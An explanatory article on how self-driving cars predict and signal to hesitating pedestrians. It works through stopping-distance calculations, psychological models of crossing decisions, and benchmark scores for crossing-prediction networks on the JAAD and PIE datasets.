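# How self-driving cars and pedestrians read each other's intentions, and what this teaches about AI agents

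## What must a car work out when someone hesitates at the kerb?

A self-driving car steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driver. On city streets it constantly meets pedestrians, and each time the two must adjust to each other. The car may slow, and the pedestrian may step out or hang back. Human drivers manage this with hardly a thought. Traffic psychologists, engineers and car companies have had to analyse the skill, because a self-driving car must predict what a pedestrian is about to do and signal what it will do itself.

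Suppose a car is driving at 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres per second, along a street with no traffic lights. Forty metres ahead, a woman has walked up to the kerb and stopped. She glances along the road and shifts her weight, but stays where she is. At its present speed, the car will take 4.8 seconds to reach the point where she would cross. This is called the time to arrival.

Suppose the brakes take effect half a second after the car decides to brake, during which it travels 4.2 metres. Suppose it then slows at 3 m/s², which is firm but tolerable for passengers. The braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 11.6 metres, so the car needs about 16 metres in all. It covers that distance in 1.9 seconds at full speed, so it must decide to brake at least that long before it would reach her. That leaves 2.9 seconds to watch her first.

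The more of that time the car uses to decide, the harder it must brake. If it decides at once, a gentle 1 m/s² is enough to stop it short of her. If it decides with one second left, it needs more than 8 m/s², close to the limit of what tyres can grip on dry asphalt. But if the car stops for everybody who stands at a kerb, each full stop and restart at 2 m/s² loses about three and a half seconds, plus however long the car and the pedestrian then wait for each other.

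At a walking pace of 1.4 m/s, the pedestrian needs 2.5 seconds to cross a lane 3.5 metres wide. If she sets off straight away, she clears the lane with more than two seconds to spare, and the car doesn't need to change speed. Her last chance to clear the lane ahead of a car that doesn't brake comes 2.5 seconds before it arrives. That is only 0.6 seconds before the car's last chance to stop comfortably, so a short hesitation can use up both chances.

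The car has to do three things in very little time. It has to infer what the pedestrian means to do. It has to show her what it will do, since she is trying to work that out too. And it has to settle with her who goes first.

### Intention, action and risk

*Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding* (Rasouli and Kotseruba, 2024) separates three questions that much of the research has treated as one. The first is the pedestrian's intention, a state of mind that nobody can observe directly, which covers what she wants or has decided to do. The second is the crossing action, which is observable and means that she crosses the road in front of the car. The third is risk, which concerns whether that action puts her in the car's way.

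People often want to cross a road but don't do so immediately. Rasouli and Kotseruba give the example of someone who wants to reach a shop on the other side. That person may wait for a signal or a safe gap in the traffic, but they still want to cross until their errand changes. Detecting that wish is therefore not enough for a car to determine whether to brake.

PIE, a collection of street videos filmed from inside a moving car, shows the size of the gap. Viewers watched clips and judged whether each pedestrian wanted to cross the street. Rasouli and Kotseruba count 1,285 of 1,834 pedestrians (70%) in the top third of the resulting scale, which represents an intention to cross. Only 499 of the 1,781 pedestrians in the action data (28%) crossed in front of the car. The gap is wider for people standing still, like the woman at the kerb. Of the short video segments set aside for testing that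 show a standing pedestrian, 74% were labelled as showing an intention to cross, but only 18% were followed by a crossing in front of the car.

Those percentages are only a rough guide to how often people who wanted to cross did not. The viewers judged whether a person wanted to cross the street at all, not necessarily in front of this car, and the two sets of video only partly overlap. Traffic lights explain much of the difference, because in more than half of the test stretches where someone intended to cross, the light was letting the car through. Even so, a car that braked whenever it detected that someone wanted to cross would mostly brake for people who were going to stay where they were.

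Crossing also isn't always dangerous. If the woman sets off with 4.8 seconds to spare, she crosses in front of the car without endangering anyone. In the PIE test data, 63% of the stretches that led to a crossing were recorded while the car was standing still. Someone who doesn't want to cross can still create danger, for example by stepping off the kerb to get round a row of bins.

Rasouli and Kotseruba measure risk by dividing the view from the car's camera into vertical strips and using a model to predict which strip the pedestrian will occupy three seconds later. The nearer the strip is to the centre, the higher the risk. This is a sensible first step, but it uses only position, so a person strolling past the bonnet of a car stopped at a red light is placed in the highest risk class. To choose a speed, the car must also estimate how soon it will reach the pedestrian.

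Rasouli and Kotseruba found that researchers write "intention prediction" and "action prediction" about equally often and, with few exceptions, mean predicting the action in both cases. *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (Ashayer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) separates intention from action, but defines intention as the internal decision to cross, which shifts with behaviour and context. Rasouli and Kotseruba use the word for a goal that traffic hardly affects, like their shopper's. The woman at the kerb has both: a steady wish to be on the other side, and a decision about this particular gap that may change twice before the car arrives. The decision matters more for the next 2.9 seconds, but if the car stops, her wish to cross makes it likely that she will take the opening.

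### Signals, and who goes first

The car needs more than a forecast of what the pedestrian will do, because she is watching the car and what she does depends on what it does. *Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) starts from the space-sharing conflict, a situation from which an observer can reasonably infer that two road users intend to occupy the same space at the same time in the near future. They need not be on a collision course yet, but they have to settle the order of access, meaning who passes first.

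The definition deliberately depends on the observer. Markkula and colleagues describe a driver who sees a pedestrian approaching the road while looking at a phone. The driver sees an obvious conflict. The pedestrian, who has not noticed the car, is unaware of any conflict, and a bystander who thinks the pedestrian has seen the car might consider a conflict only possible. Each judges the situation from the information they have. The car at 40 metres must do the same, and it has to infer, among other things, whether the woman has seen it.

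Markkula and colleagues reserve the word "interaction" for cases where both parties adapt. If she waits and the car sweeps past without any adjustment to her, only she has behaved interactively. To adapt to each other they need signals, which come in two kinds:

- An implicit signal is behaviour that changes a road user's own movement or perception and that others can also read as a message. Braking early is one, and so is a step towards the road or a turn of the head.
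- An explicit signal leaves the sender's own movement and perception unchanged and serves only as a message: a wave, a flash of the headlights, or lights and text on an external display fitted to the outside of the car.

Under this definition a signal does not have to be deliberate. A car that holds its speed gives her information even if nobody designed it to. A driverless car has fewer implicit signals than a human driver. People show what they are attending to by where they look, but cameras and laser scanners generally don't, so the only implicit signal left is the way the car moves.

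Timing makes a large difference to how clearly a car's movement communicates. At constant speed, the car's time to arrival falls by one second every second. If the car starts braking at 3 m/s² from 36 metres away, the time to arrival starts to rise by about half a second per second. If it waits until the last 11.6 metres to brake equally hard, the time to arrival keeps falling, but at half the usual rate. To someone at the kerb, only the early braking looks plainly like yielding, which means slowing or stopping to let her go first. *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model* (2025) uses this rate of change to calculate how strong a cue a car should give. In the model, the car should give pronounced cues in ambiguous encounters with rather small time gaps, but none when the gap is very large, since the pedestrian would probably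 cross anyway. This result is calculated from a model of pedestrians, so it is a reason to expect the pattern on a real street rather than evidence of it.

Human drivers and pedestrians do trade signals in this way. Lee and Domeyer's *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions* describes a study of natural encounters in the United States, in which both sides gave cues in 60% of encounters, usually near the start. Later in the encounter, typically only one side was still signalling. Two-way exchange on the move was rarest at zebra crossings and stop signs, where the road layout already settles much of the question. The street in the example has neither, so the two of them have more to work out.

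### From sensors to brakes

The traditional design splits the car's work into stages, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) lists as perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception finds the woman in the sensor data, classifies her as a pedestrian and estimates her position and speed. Prediction forecasts where she will be over the next several seconds, and may include one future where she stays put and another where she steps out. Planning uses these forecasts to choose the car's path and speed. Control turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking.

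The car can plan well without being certain what the pedestrian will do. If it slows to 20 km/h, its stopping distance drops from about 16 metres to about 8. It can then stop more easily if she steps out, and it loses little time if she stays where she is. Slowing down is also an implicit signal to her.

Separate stages are easier to debug and replace, but information can get lost between them. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) call the interfaces brittle because engineers may tune perception to detection scores that have little to do with good planning, and prediction may produce futures that the planner cannot use effectively. In the running example, perception might give prediction only a box marked "pedestrian, speed zero", leaving out the pedestrian's glance and shift of weight, which are most of the evidence about her intention.

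Newer systems learn the stages together, so training uses errors in the final plan to correct the earlier stages too. Engineers call this "end-to-end" learning, although Guan and colleagues stress that many such systems keep recognisable internal parts. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, describes one such design in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Two components interpret the scene, one built for rapid reactions and the other for unusual situations that need more reasoning. Both feed a third, which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own path. Waymo trains these components together, and a separate layer checks each proposed path before the car follows it.

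Companies disagree about how much structure a self-driving system should keep. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing single networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands, while Waymo says that pure end-to-end systems did not meet its safety bar. Axios also points out that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with its head start. The systems may differ less than the rivalry suggests. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* rejects the common view that Waymo's system is a collection of handwritten rules. The choice of design affects what people can check afterwards, because a system with a separate prediction step can output the probability it gave to the woman at the kerb stepping out, while a single network may output only the braking.

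### Why this case is worth studying

A general-purpose agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that carries out varied tasks for a user over many steps. It faces a similar problem to the car, because an instruction is only partial evidence of what the user wants, and the agent has to decide whether to act, wait or ask before it can be sure.

Evidence on how well machines handle that kind of uncertainty is hard to get, but traffic provides an unusual amount of it. The car and the pedestrian are strangers, so the car can't use knowledge of her habits to predict what she will do. Within seconds she either steps out or stays on the kerb, which shows whether the forecast was right. But the outcome reveals only her action. If she stays on the kerb, nobody learns whether she had changed her mind or was only being careful, and Markkula and colleagues see no clear-cut, objective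 way to determine whether a road user holds a given intention.

The systems are also in daily use, at a scale few experiments could match. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports more than 200 million miles of driving, and Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, counts 13 operating areas across the United States. In November 2026 Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide after repeated incidents in construction zones led California's regulators to step in, as Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Those incidents had little to do with pedestrians, but by the end of the month Waymo had also recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, in part because they had failed to stay stopped when police officers on foot signalled to them by hand, according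 to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. In August Waymo had singled out police hand signals as a case where the car must understand a person's intent in context. It had called models that combine vision and language crucial for this, though too slow for real-time control.

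## Why do pedestrians hesitate, and how do they read an approaching car?

The woman at the kerb must judge whether she can cross before the car arrives and, if she can't, whether it will stop for her. She hesitates when she has given up on crossing ahead of the car but isn't yet sure that it is stopping.

### Which gaps people accept

In traffic research, a pedestrian who crosses ahead of an oncoming car "accepts the gap", and one who lets the car pass "rejects" it. The car's time to arrival has the largest influence on this decision. *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2024) analyses an experiment in which 20 people in virtual-reality headsets stood beside a two-lane road. A car appeared 2.3, 4.6 or 6.9 seconds away, travelling at 25 or 50 km/h, and the participants pressed a button as soon as they felt safe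 to cross. More of them chose to cross ahead of the car when its time to arrival was longer.

When two cars have the same time to arrival, people are also more willing to cross in front of the faster one, which is further away. With only 20 people, the difference in how many accepted the gap narrowly missed statistical significance. The effect was clearer in the timing, as people pressed the button sooner for the faster car at 4.6 seconds. Terwilliger, Toyoda and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of Pedestrian Crossing Decisions Based on Vehicle Trajectories*, found a similar pattern on real streets, using cameras in cars driven around Boston. People stepped in front of cars doing 20–30 mph with less time to spare than in front of those doing 10–20 mph.

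That habit is risky because a faster car needs a longer time gap to stop. With the same half-second delay and the same braking as before, a car at 60 km/h needs about 55 metres to stop. It would cover that distance in 3.3 seconds without braking, compared with 1.9 seconds for the stopping distance at 30 km/h. If someone steps out three seconds ahead of a car, it can stop comfortably from 30 km/h but would have to brake harder from 60 km/h.

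People may misjudge fast cars. Terwilliger and colleagues also ran an online test in which 66 people watched a car vanish and pressed a key when they thought it would have reached a line. They pressed too late when the car was going 30 mph, and too early when it was far away and going 5 mph.

Another explanation is looming, the growth of the car's image in the eye as it approaches. Tian, Markkula and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing Pedestrian Crossing Decision-making in Interactions with Continuous Traffic*, give the rate at which the car's visual angle grows as

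wv / (Z² + w²/4)

where w is the car's width, v its speed and Z its distance. For a car 1.95 metres wide and 4.8 seconds away, the rate is about 0.010 radians per second at 30 km/h but only 0.005 at 60 km/h. A pedestrian who relies on looming will therefore see the faster car as the smaller threat.

The effect of waiting is less clear. Some studies have found that people take bigger risks the longer they wait, while others have found that those who wait are more cautious. Tian and colleagues cite a meta-study that found too little evidence for a linear relationship between waiting time and risk-taking. The effect is hard to measure partly because cautious people turn down more gaps and so wait longer, which can hide any growth in impatience.

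Their own model leaves out waiting time. It calculates the probability of accepting a gap from the looming rate and two comparisons: whether the car looks at least as threatening as the worst one the pedestrian has already let pass, and whether the next gap looks better. Adding the comparisons significantly improved the model's predictions of what people did in a walk-in traffic simulator. If the model is right, a car would learn more from which gaps the woman has turned down than from how long she has stood there.

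### Crossing early or crossing late

When a car yields, people tend to cross either well before it has slowed or once it is clearly yielding. In a simulator experiment by Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), reported in *Modeling Pedestrian Crossing Behavior*, people could cross between two cars three or five seconds apart, and in some trials the second car braked. The crossings fell into an early and a late group, which the researchers could separate cleanly by whether the person set off before the car had slowed to two-thirds of its initial speed.

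Pedestrians who cross early judge the gap, while those who cross late judge whether the car is yielding, and speed affects the two judgements in opposite ways. The virtual-reality experiment shows this in the eight of its 14 scenarios where the car braked from the moment it appeared. People crossed sooner in front of a fast car when it started 6.9 seconds away, but sooner in front of a slow car when it started 2.3 seconds away, presumably because a slow car nearby looks as if it is stopping. At 4.6 seconds both effects appeared, one early in the trial and one late, and they cancelled out in the average crossing time.

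The woman at the kerb can cross early only until the car is 2.5 seconds away. After that, she has to watch for signs that it is yielding. In two experiments reported in *Cognitive Mechanisms of Behaviour Estimation* (Tzigieras, 2025), people judged whether an approaching car was stopping. Their judgements depended on its braking, speed, time to arrival and earlier movement. A model based on deceleration alone did poorly when the car held a constant speed. Predictions improved when the model included people's expectation that the driver would do whatever served the driver best. On this account, people rely on expectation while the car is far away and on what they see as it gets closer.

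Pedestrians also respond to how a car brakes. *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Crosato, Tian and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies in which people felt comfortable and set off quickly when a car braked early and lightly, but drew back when it braked harshly. A car that creeps towards them while yielding can be hard to interpret.

In the Boston recordings, only 34% of drivers slowed so much that their time to arrival was rising before the pedestrian stepped out, although Terwilliger and colleagues conclude from these recordings that pedestrians tend not to cross unless drivers do this. The data also include nobody who stayed on the kerb, so they can't show how much the slowing influenced the decision to cross.

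Pedestrians have good reason to wait for proof that a driver will yield. *Using Infrastructure to Boost Safety in a PNT World* (Haddad and Bhat, 2025) analysed more than 1,000 hours of video from two junctions with traffic lights in Austin, Texas, and found that drivers failed to yield in 13.3% of 2,767 encounters. The rate was 12.4% when pedestrians followed the rules and 34.8% when they crossed against the signal or outside the crosswalk, though the second figure is based on only about 115 encounters. Drivers also failed to yield to 23.2% of pedestrians who looked over 40, twice the rate for young adults.

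### Evidence that builds up to a decision

Psychologists often model a decision as evidence that accumulates, with some randomness, until there is enough to act on. Pekkanen, Giles and colleagues (2021), in *Variable-Drift Diffusion Models of Pedestrian Road-Crossing Decisions*, apply this idea to crossing the road. Their equation for the evidence A in favour of crossing is

dA/dt = −αA + s(t) + ε(t)

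The drift, s(t), is the evidence the pedestrian gets from what she sees at that moment. It is positive when the scene favours crossing and negative when it doesn't. The term −αA makes old evidence fade, and ε(t) is random noise. She starts to cross when A reaches a threshold.

The drift depends on an adjusted time to arrival, T. For a car that is still approaching, the two most important parts are

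T = τ + β(τ̇ + 1)

where τ is the ordinary time to arrival and τ̇ is the rate at which it changes. At constant speed τ̇ is −1, so the second part vanishes. When the car brakes, the second part becomes positive and T jumps. The full model also has a term for distance, which lets it reproduce the greater willingness to cross before faster cars, and one for an external display. The drift is then

s = arctan[m(T − T*)]

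Here T* is the critical value at which the evidence favors neither option, and m sets how sharply the drift responds. The arctan function keeps the drift bounded, however long the gap.

Suppose the woman first looks when the car is 40 metres away and travelling at 30 km/h. This example uses illustrative values of T* = 4.5 seconds, β = 2 seconds, m = 1 and α = 0.5 per second, with a threshold of 1. It omits the noise, the distance term and the display. In one case, the car starts braking at 3 m/s² after half a second, when it is 36 metres away. In the other, it brakes equally hard but only after three seconds, when it is 15 metres away.

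| Seconds since she looked | Early braking: time to arrival (s) | Early braking: evidence | Late braking: time to arrival (s) | Late braking: evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 | 0 | 4.8 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 0.02 | 4.3 | 0.02 |
| 1.0 | 4.7 | 0.59 | 3.8 | −0.17 |
| 1.4 | 5.2 | 1: she sets off | 3.4 | −0.40 |
| 3.0 | | | 1.8 | −1.38 |
| 4.0 | | | 1.5 | −1.58 |
| 5.0 | | | 1.9 | −1.09 |
| 6.4 | | | stopped | 1: she sets off |

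When the car brakes early, the pedestrian starts crossing after 1.4 seconds, while the car is still 29 metres away and moving at 20 km/h. When it brakes late, she waits five seconds longer and starts just over half a second after the car has stopped. By the time the late-braking car starts to slow, she has built up much evidence against crossing that new evidence must outweigh. Late braking is also a weaker cue that the car is yielding.

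If the second car had not braked at all, it would have passed her after 4.8 seconds, and she would have set off at about 6.6 seconds. With these settings, the car's late stop saves her only 0.2 seconds.

Noise makes the timing vary. When a gap is borderline, a run of favourable noise pushes some people over the threshold early, and they cross. For everyone else, the evidence then favours waiting, so they wait until the car is clearly yielding or has passed. A single continuous process can therefore produce both early and late crossings.

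Pekkanen and colleagues estimated most of the model's parameters from the same virtual-reality experiment. They used a single set for all 20 people because each had done too few trials to model separately. Wang and colleagues consider the model's numerical fit limited.

### Making the best of noisy eyesight

The accumulation model describes how a decision unfolds, but researchers had to write its responses to distance and braking into the equations. In their virtual-reality study, Wang and colleagues instead look for the best possible behaviour for someone with imperfect eyesight, an approach known as bounded optimality. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. The simulated pedestrian gains 20 points for crossing safely, loses 20 for a collision and receives a small penalty for lost time.

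Wang and colleagues made their model pedestrian more human by adding noisy vision, which makes distance harder to judge the further away the car is, and looming aversion, a penalty for crossing when the car looks close to arriving. They trained four versions of the model and checked them against four patterns from earlier research.

| Pattern | Neither | Looming aversion only | Noisy vision only | Both |
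|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people cross when the time to arrival is longer | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More people cross before a faster car at the same time to arrival | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| People cross sooner before a slow car that yields nearby | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| People cross sooner when the car stops further away | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Average error in mean crossing time | 2.90 s | 0.94 s | 1.30 s | 0.34 s |

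The version with neither feature takes every safe gap immediately. With noisy vision alone, the simulated pedestrian accepts fewer short gaps and is more willing to cross in front of faster cars. In the model, that willingness is the best policy for someone with noisy vision, though it is usually explained as a bias. Wang and colleagues think this is because, for a given gap, estimates of the car's arrival time vary more when the car is slow, which makes caution worthwhile, but they admit they can't fully explain the effect.

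The result shows that this behaviour doesn't require a bias, but people may still have one, as those who misjudged the vanishing car apparently did. The policy is optimal only for the rewards the researchers chose. They also assumed looming aversion, and without it the model doesn't reproduce how people respond to a car that stops well short of them. The data are the same button presses, from 20 people, that Pekkanen and colleagues used, so the two accounts don't independently confirm each other. Wang (2026) has since used bounded optimality as the framework for a doctoral thesis on road crossing.

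The practical advice for a car is much the same whichever account is right. The car should expect people to cross with less time to spare when it is going faster, and stopping well short of them will probably get them to start crossing sooner.

### Does it matter where the driver is looking?

A human driver can also look, nod or wave, which a driverless car can't. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. For *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (2021), Lee, Madigan and colleagues observed 701 encounters at six sites in Leeds, Munich and Athens. Drivers rarely sounded the horn or flashed their headlights, and neither drivers nor pedestrians gestured much. Pedestrians surveyed after crossing were more likely to say they had relied on the vehicle's behaviour than on signals from the driver.

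Those sites had a 50 km/h speed limit, and Lee and colleagues studied slower streets separately. Roadside observers can also count hand waves more easily than they can tell what a pedestrian reads in a driver's face.

Other researchers have run "ghost driver" studies, in which a hidden person drives the car so that the driver's seat looks empty. The studies that Lyu, Lee and colleagues (2024) cite in *A distributed simulation study to investigate pedestrians’ road-crossing decisions and head movements* found no difference in how pedestrians responded.

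*The effect of drivers' eye contact on pedestrians' perceived safety* (Onkhar, Bazilinskyy and colleagues, 2022) lists further experiments with mixed results. Faas and colleagues tested 65 people, who felt safer when the driver made eye contact than when the driver was reading a newspaper or hidden behind blacked-out windows. But the time at which they started crossing didn't differ significantly between these conditions. Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues likewise found that the timing of 24 people's decisions didn't differ significantly between attentive and distracted drivers. Samples this small can easily miss a modest effect.

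In their own, much larger experiment, Onkhar and colleagues showed 1,835 people 13 videos online, twice each, and asked them to hold down a key whenever they felt safe to cross. The car yielded in 11 of the videos. When it stopped, 50% of viewers were holding the key if the driver had looked at them from the start of braking, compared with 31% if the driver had not yet looked. People felt less safe when the driver had been looking at them and then looked away as the car stopped than when there had been no eye contact at all.

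Gaze mattered much less when it conflicted with the car's movement. It had little effect when the car didn't slow down, and most people released the key as soon as the car pulled away, whatever the driver was doing. The experiment also made people more likely to notice gaze, because the car approached at only 13 km/h in a zoomed-in view, the instructions mentioned eye contact, and participants were asked about it after each video. On a real street, reflections or darkness often hide the driver's face.

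Eye contact seems to reassure pedestrians about a slow car that is already braking, but there is less evidence that it affects when they step into the road. With a driverless car, pedestrians would miss eye contact most at low speed and close range, which is one argument for fitting external displays.

### What a person standing still may be doing

The woman at the kerb may be undecided about crossing. She may also have decided to let the car go first, be waiting for a friend and not want to cross, or be absorbed in her phone and not have noticed the car. Stopping helps her if she is undecided. If she has already given way, stopping leaves her and the car each waiting for the other to go, and if she doesn't want to cross, it wastes time. The situation is most dangerous if she is distracted, because she may step out without looking.

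The accumulation model shows why these cases are hard to tell apart. In Pekkanen and colleagues' version, a person who wants to cross is undecided until she goes. Theisen, Schießl and colleagues (2024), in *Pedestrians’ road-crossing decisions*, compare models that have a second threshold, at which the person decides not to cross. A pedestrian who has reached that threshold stands still, just like one who hasn't decided yet. So does someone who isn't weighing up this gap at all, because she doesn't want to cross or hasn't seen the car.

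Head movements help somewhat in predicting whether a pedestrian will cross. Lyu and colleagues put 25 pairs of people in linked simulators, one as the driver and the other as the pedestrian, for 32 trials each. In some trials a program drove the car instead. Head-turning differed significantly depending on whether the pedestrian went on to cross, and it increased in the last two seconds before a crossing. That gives a car about two seconds' notice at best. Because every pedestrian in the experiment had been asked to decide about crossing, the result can't show how to recognise someone who isn't considering it, such as a person waiting for a friend.

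Lyu and colleagues also point out that software which predicts crossing from posture and motion may do worse once a pedestrian stops walking. Even her gaze may not show whether she is undecided or giving way, since she watches the car in both cases. The difference may become visible only when the car slows. An undecided pedestrian will then probably cross, while one who is giving way, waiting for a friend or looking at her phone will probably stay where she is, at least for a moment.

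## How do machines predict whether someone will cross?

A car can learn what a pedestrian wants by slowing down and watching how she responds, but it needs a forecast to judge whether slowing down is worthwhile. Most published research reduces the problem to a single task. A program receives about half a second of video (16 frames) from a camera in the car and outputs the probability that a particular pedestrian will cross one to two seconds later. An output of at least 0.5 usually counts as a prediction that she will cross. Rasouli and Kotseruba call this action prediction.

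A car at 30 km/h can start braking 8.3 metres sooner for each second of warning, so two seconds' warning gives it enough room to stop comfortably.

Half a second of video shows little of what led a pedestrian to hesitate, though. It may show her turning her head or shifting her weight, but it can't show which gaps in the traffic she has already turned down.

### JAAD, PIE and the shared test

To train and test such programs, researchers need recordings that show what each pedestrian went on to do. They mostly use two collections, both filmed from moving cars. JAAD, short for Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving, has 346 clips from North America and Europe, in sun, rain and snow. In *Are They Going to Cross?*, Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2017) supplied boxes marking the pedestrians in the image and notes on their behaviour and the surroundings. JAAD describes the car's speed only in words,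 such as "moving slow" or "decelerating".

Two years later, *PIE* (Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset of the same name that has nearly ten times as many frames and follows pedestrians for longer. It includes the car's measured speed, position and heading, but it was all filmed in Toronto in clear weather. The standard task uses what the pedestrians did, not viewers' judgements of what they wanted to do.

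JAAD comes in two versions that give very different results. JAADbeh contains only the 686 pedestrians who crossed or seemed to intend to. JAADall adds everyone else in view, including people with no apparent interest in the road.

Early studies tested their models in different ways, which made progress hard to measure. *Benchmark for Evaluating Pedestrian Action Prediction* (Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos, 2021) therefore proposed common rules for both datasets, including the half-second of video and the one-to-two-second horizon. *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (Rahman, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies these rules and holds back 117 of JAAD's videos and one of PIE's six recording sets for testing. It starts a new clip every three frames, so one pedestrian can supply as many as 11 overlapping clips. The number of clips therefore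 overstates the number of people in the data.

### One model, step by step

Rahman and colleagues' own model, ADAPT, uses most of the kinds of evidence that researchers have tried. For each frame it receives 41 numbers about movement:

- One number is the car's speed.
- Four numbers give the position and size of the box around the pedestrian.
- The remaining 36 describe her pose, using the estimated positions of 17 points on the body, such as the shoulders and knees.

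The box is hard to interpret because the car's own motion changes its size. A car that starts 40 metres away at 30 km/h covers 4.4 metres during the clip, so the woman's box grows by about 12% even if she stands still. Knowing the car's speed helps a network separate this growth from her movement.

Pose can help predict whether people standing close to the road will cross. Waymo's *utilizing key point and pose estimation* (2022) describes pedestrians in San Francisco who wait on the edge of the crosswalk at a red light. They often look as if they are about to walk in front of the car, but may cross behind it. Waymo used points on the body to understand such people better.

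ADAPT also receives four images per frame. Two are close-ups of the pedestrian, one an ordinary picture and the other a map of distances. The other two show the whole scene, one labelling each pixel as road, pavement, vehicle and so on, and the other mapping distances. An image network turns all four into numbers. ADAPT then merges each pair and calculates how much weight to give the close-up and the wider scene in each case.

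Meanwhile, another network processes the 41 movement numbers frame by frame. ADAPT now has two visual summaries and one movement summary for each frame. It updates each summary using the two most relevant of the three. A final network combines the summaries from all 16 frames into the probability that the person will cross. The calculation takes about 17 milliseconds, during which a car at 30 km/h travels 14 centimetres.

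Rahman and colleagues give errors on the rarer outcome more weight during training. If 18% of pedestrians cross, an error on someone who crosses counts 4.6 times as much as an error on someone who doesn't. This makes the network less likely to miss people who cross, but it also inflates the output. For a pedestrian whose real chance of crossing is 18%, an ideal model trained this way would output 0.5. Engineers would have to correct this inflation before a car could use the output as a probability.

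### What recurrent networks, graphs and transformers add

Other models use similar evidence but differ in how they connect it across time and across the scene. A recurrent network reads the frames in order and keeps a running summary, *h*, which it updates with each new frame, *x*:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Suppose two pedestrians are in the same spot in the last frame, but one strode there and the other had been slowing down. The network's summaries of them will differ, even though the last frame might look much the same. *Multi-Modal Hybrid Architecture for Pedestrian Action Prediction* (2020) uses recurrent networks for the movement of the pedestrian and the car, and convolutional networks, which detect local patterns in images, for the surroundings.

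A graph represents the scene as a set of objects with links between them. Stanford's *Spatiotemporal Relationship Reasoning for Pedestrian Intent Prediction* describes an early system that links objects within and across video frames and feeds the graph to a recurrent network. *TrajFusionNet+* (Landry and Akhloufi, 2026) uses a simpler graph with the pedestrian at its centre. Links connect her to two other pedestrians, two vehicles, two points on the road and one on the pavement, and each link holds a distance and an angle. The network then doesn't have to work out from raw pixels how close she is to the road, although the distances are measured in the image, not in metres on the ground.

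Transformers compare all parts of the input with one another and learn how much weight to give each comparison. In a recurrent network, information from the first frame must pass through 15 updates to influence the final summary, whereas a transformer links the first and last frames directly. TrajFusionNet+ also uses a transformer to forecast the pedestrian's box and the car's speed over the next two seconds. It draws the past and predicted boxes onto the images so that another part of the model can relate the pedestrian's path to the road and the traffic.

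Landry and Akhloufi removed these parts one at a time and measured the effect on the F1 score. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the people who cross and raises fewer false alarms. Without the forecast, F1 on PIE fell from 0.87 to 0.84, and without the car's speed it fell to 0.81. On JAADall, leaving the boxes off the images lowered it from 0.73 to 0.64. Removing the graph lowered F1 by only 0.01 on either dataset, so the graph adds little once the other parts are in place.

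### How good are the scores?

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), so it is low if either is low. Precision is the share of predicted crossings that happen, and recall is the share of actual crossings that the model predicts. Researchers also report AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen person who crosses a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

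ADAPT and TrajFusionNet+ have some of the best scores published in 2026:

| Test set | Model | Accuracy | AUC | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE | TrajFusionNet+ | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| JAADall | ADAPT | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| JAADbeh | ADAPT | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.92 |

An accuracy of 91% on JAADall sounds impressive, but most people in that dataset don't cross. The published scores imply that about 18% of the test cases are crossings. For every 1,000 cases, ADAPT's results then work out roughly as follows:

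| | Person crosses | Person does not cross |
|---|---|---|
| ADAPT predicts a crossing | 140 | 49 |
| ADAPT predicts no crossing | 40 | 771 |

ADAPT is right 911 times out of 1,000. A program that always predicted "no crossing" would be right 820 times without using the video, and would miss every crossing. ADAPT makes about half as many errors, 89 instead of 180, but it still misses more than a fifth of the crossings.

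A worse model can have higher accuracy. In Landry and Akhloufi's comparison of 16 models on JAADall, a 2023 model called PedFormer has the highest accuracy, 93%, but the lowest F1, 0.54. It missed more than half the crossings. Its figures are consistent with a test in which about 9% of cases were crossings. In such a test, always predicting "no crossing" would be about 91% accurate.

F1 has the opposite weakness when most people do cross. ADAPT's figures for JAADbeh imply that around two-thirds of the cases were crossings, so always predicting "crossing" would give an F1 of 0.80, barely below ADAPT's 0.83. ADAPT's AUC of 0.70 gives a better idea of how hard it is to separate people who cross from people who only look as if they might.

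Progress on PIE has also slowed. The best F1 in Landry and Akhloufi's comparison rose from 0.78 among the 2020 models to 0.86 in 2022, and has gained only 0.01 since. Azarmi, Rezaei and Wang (2025), in *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models*, count 719 test samples in PIE. With a test set of that size, chance alone shifts an accuracy of 93% by about one percentage point, which is as large as the gap between many of the leading models.

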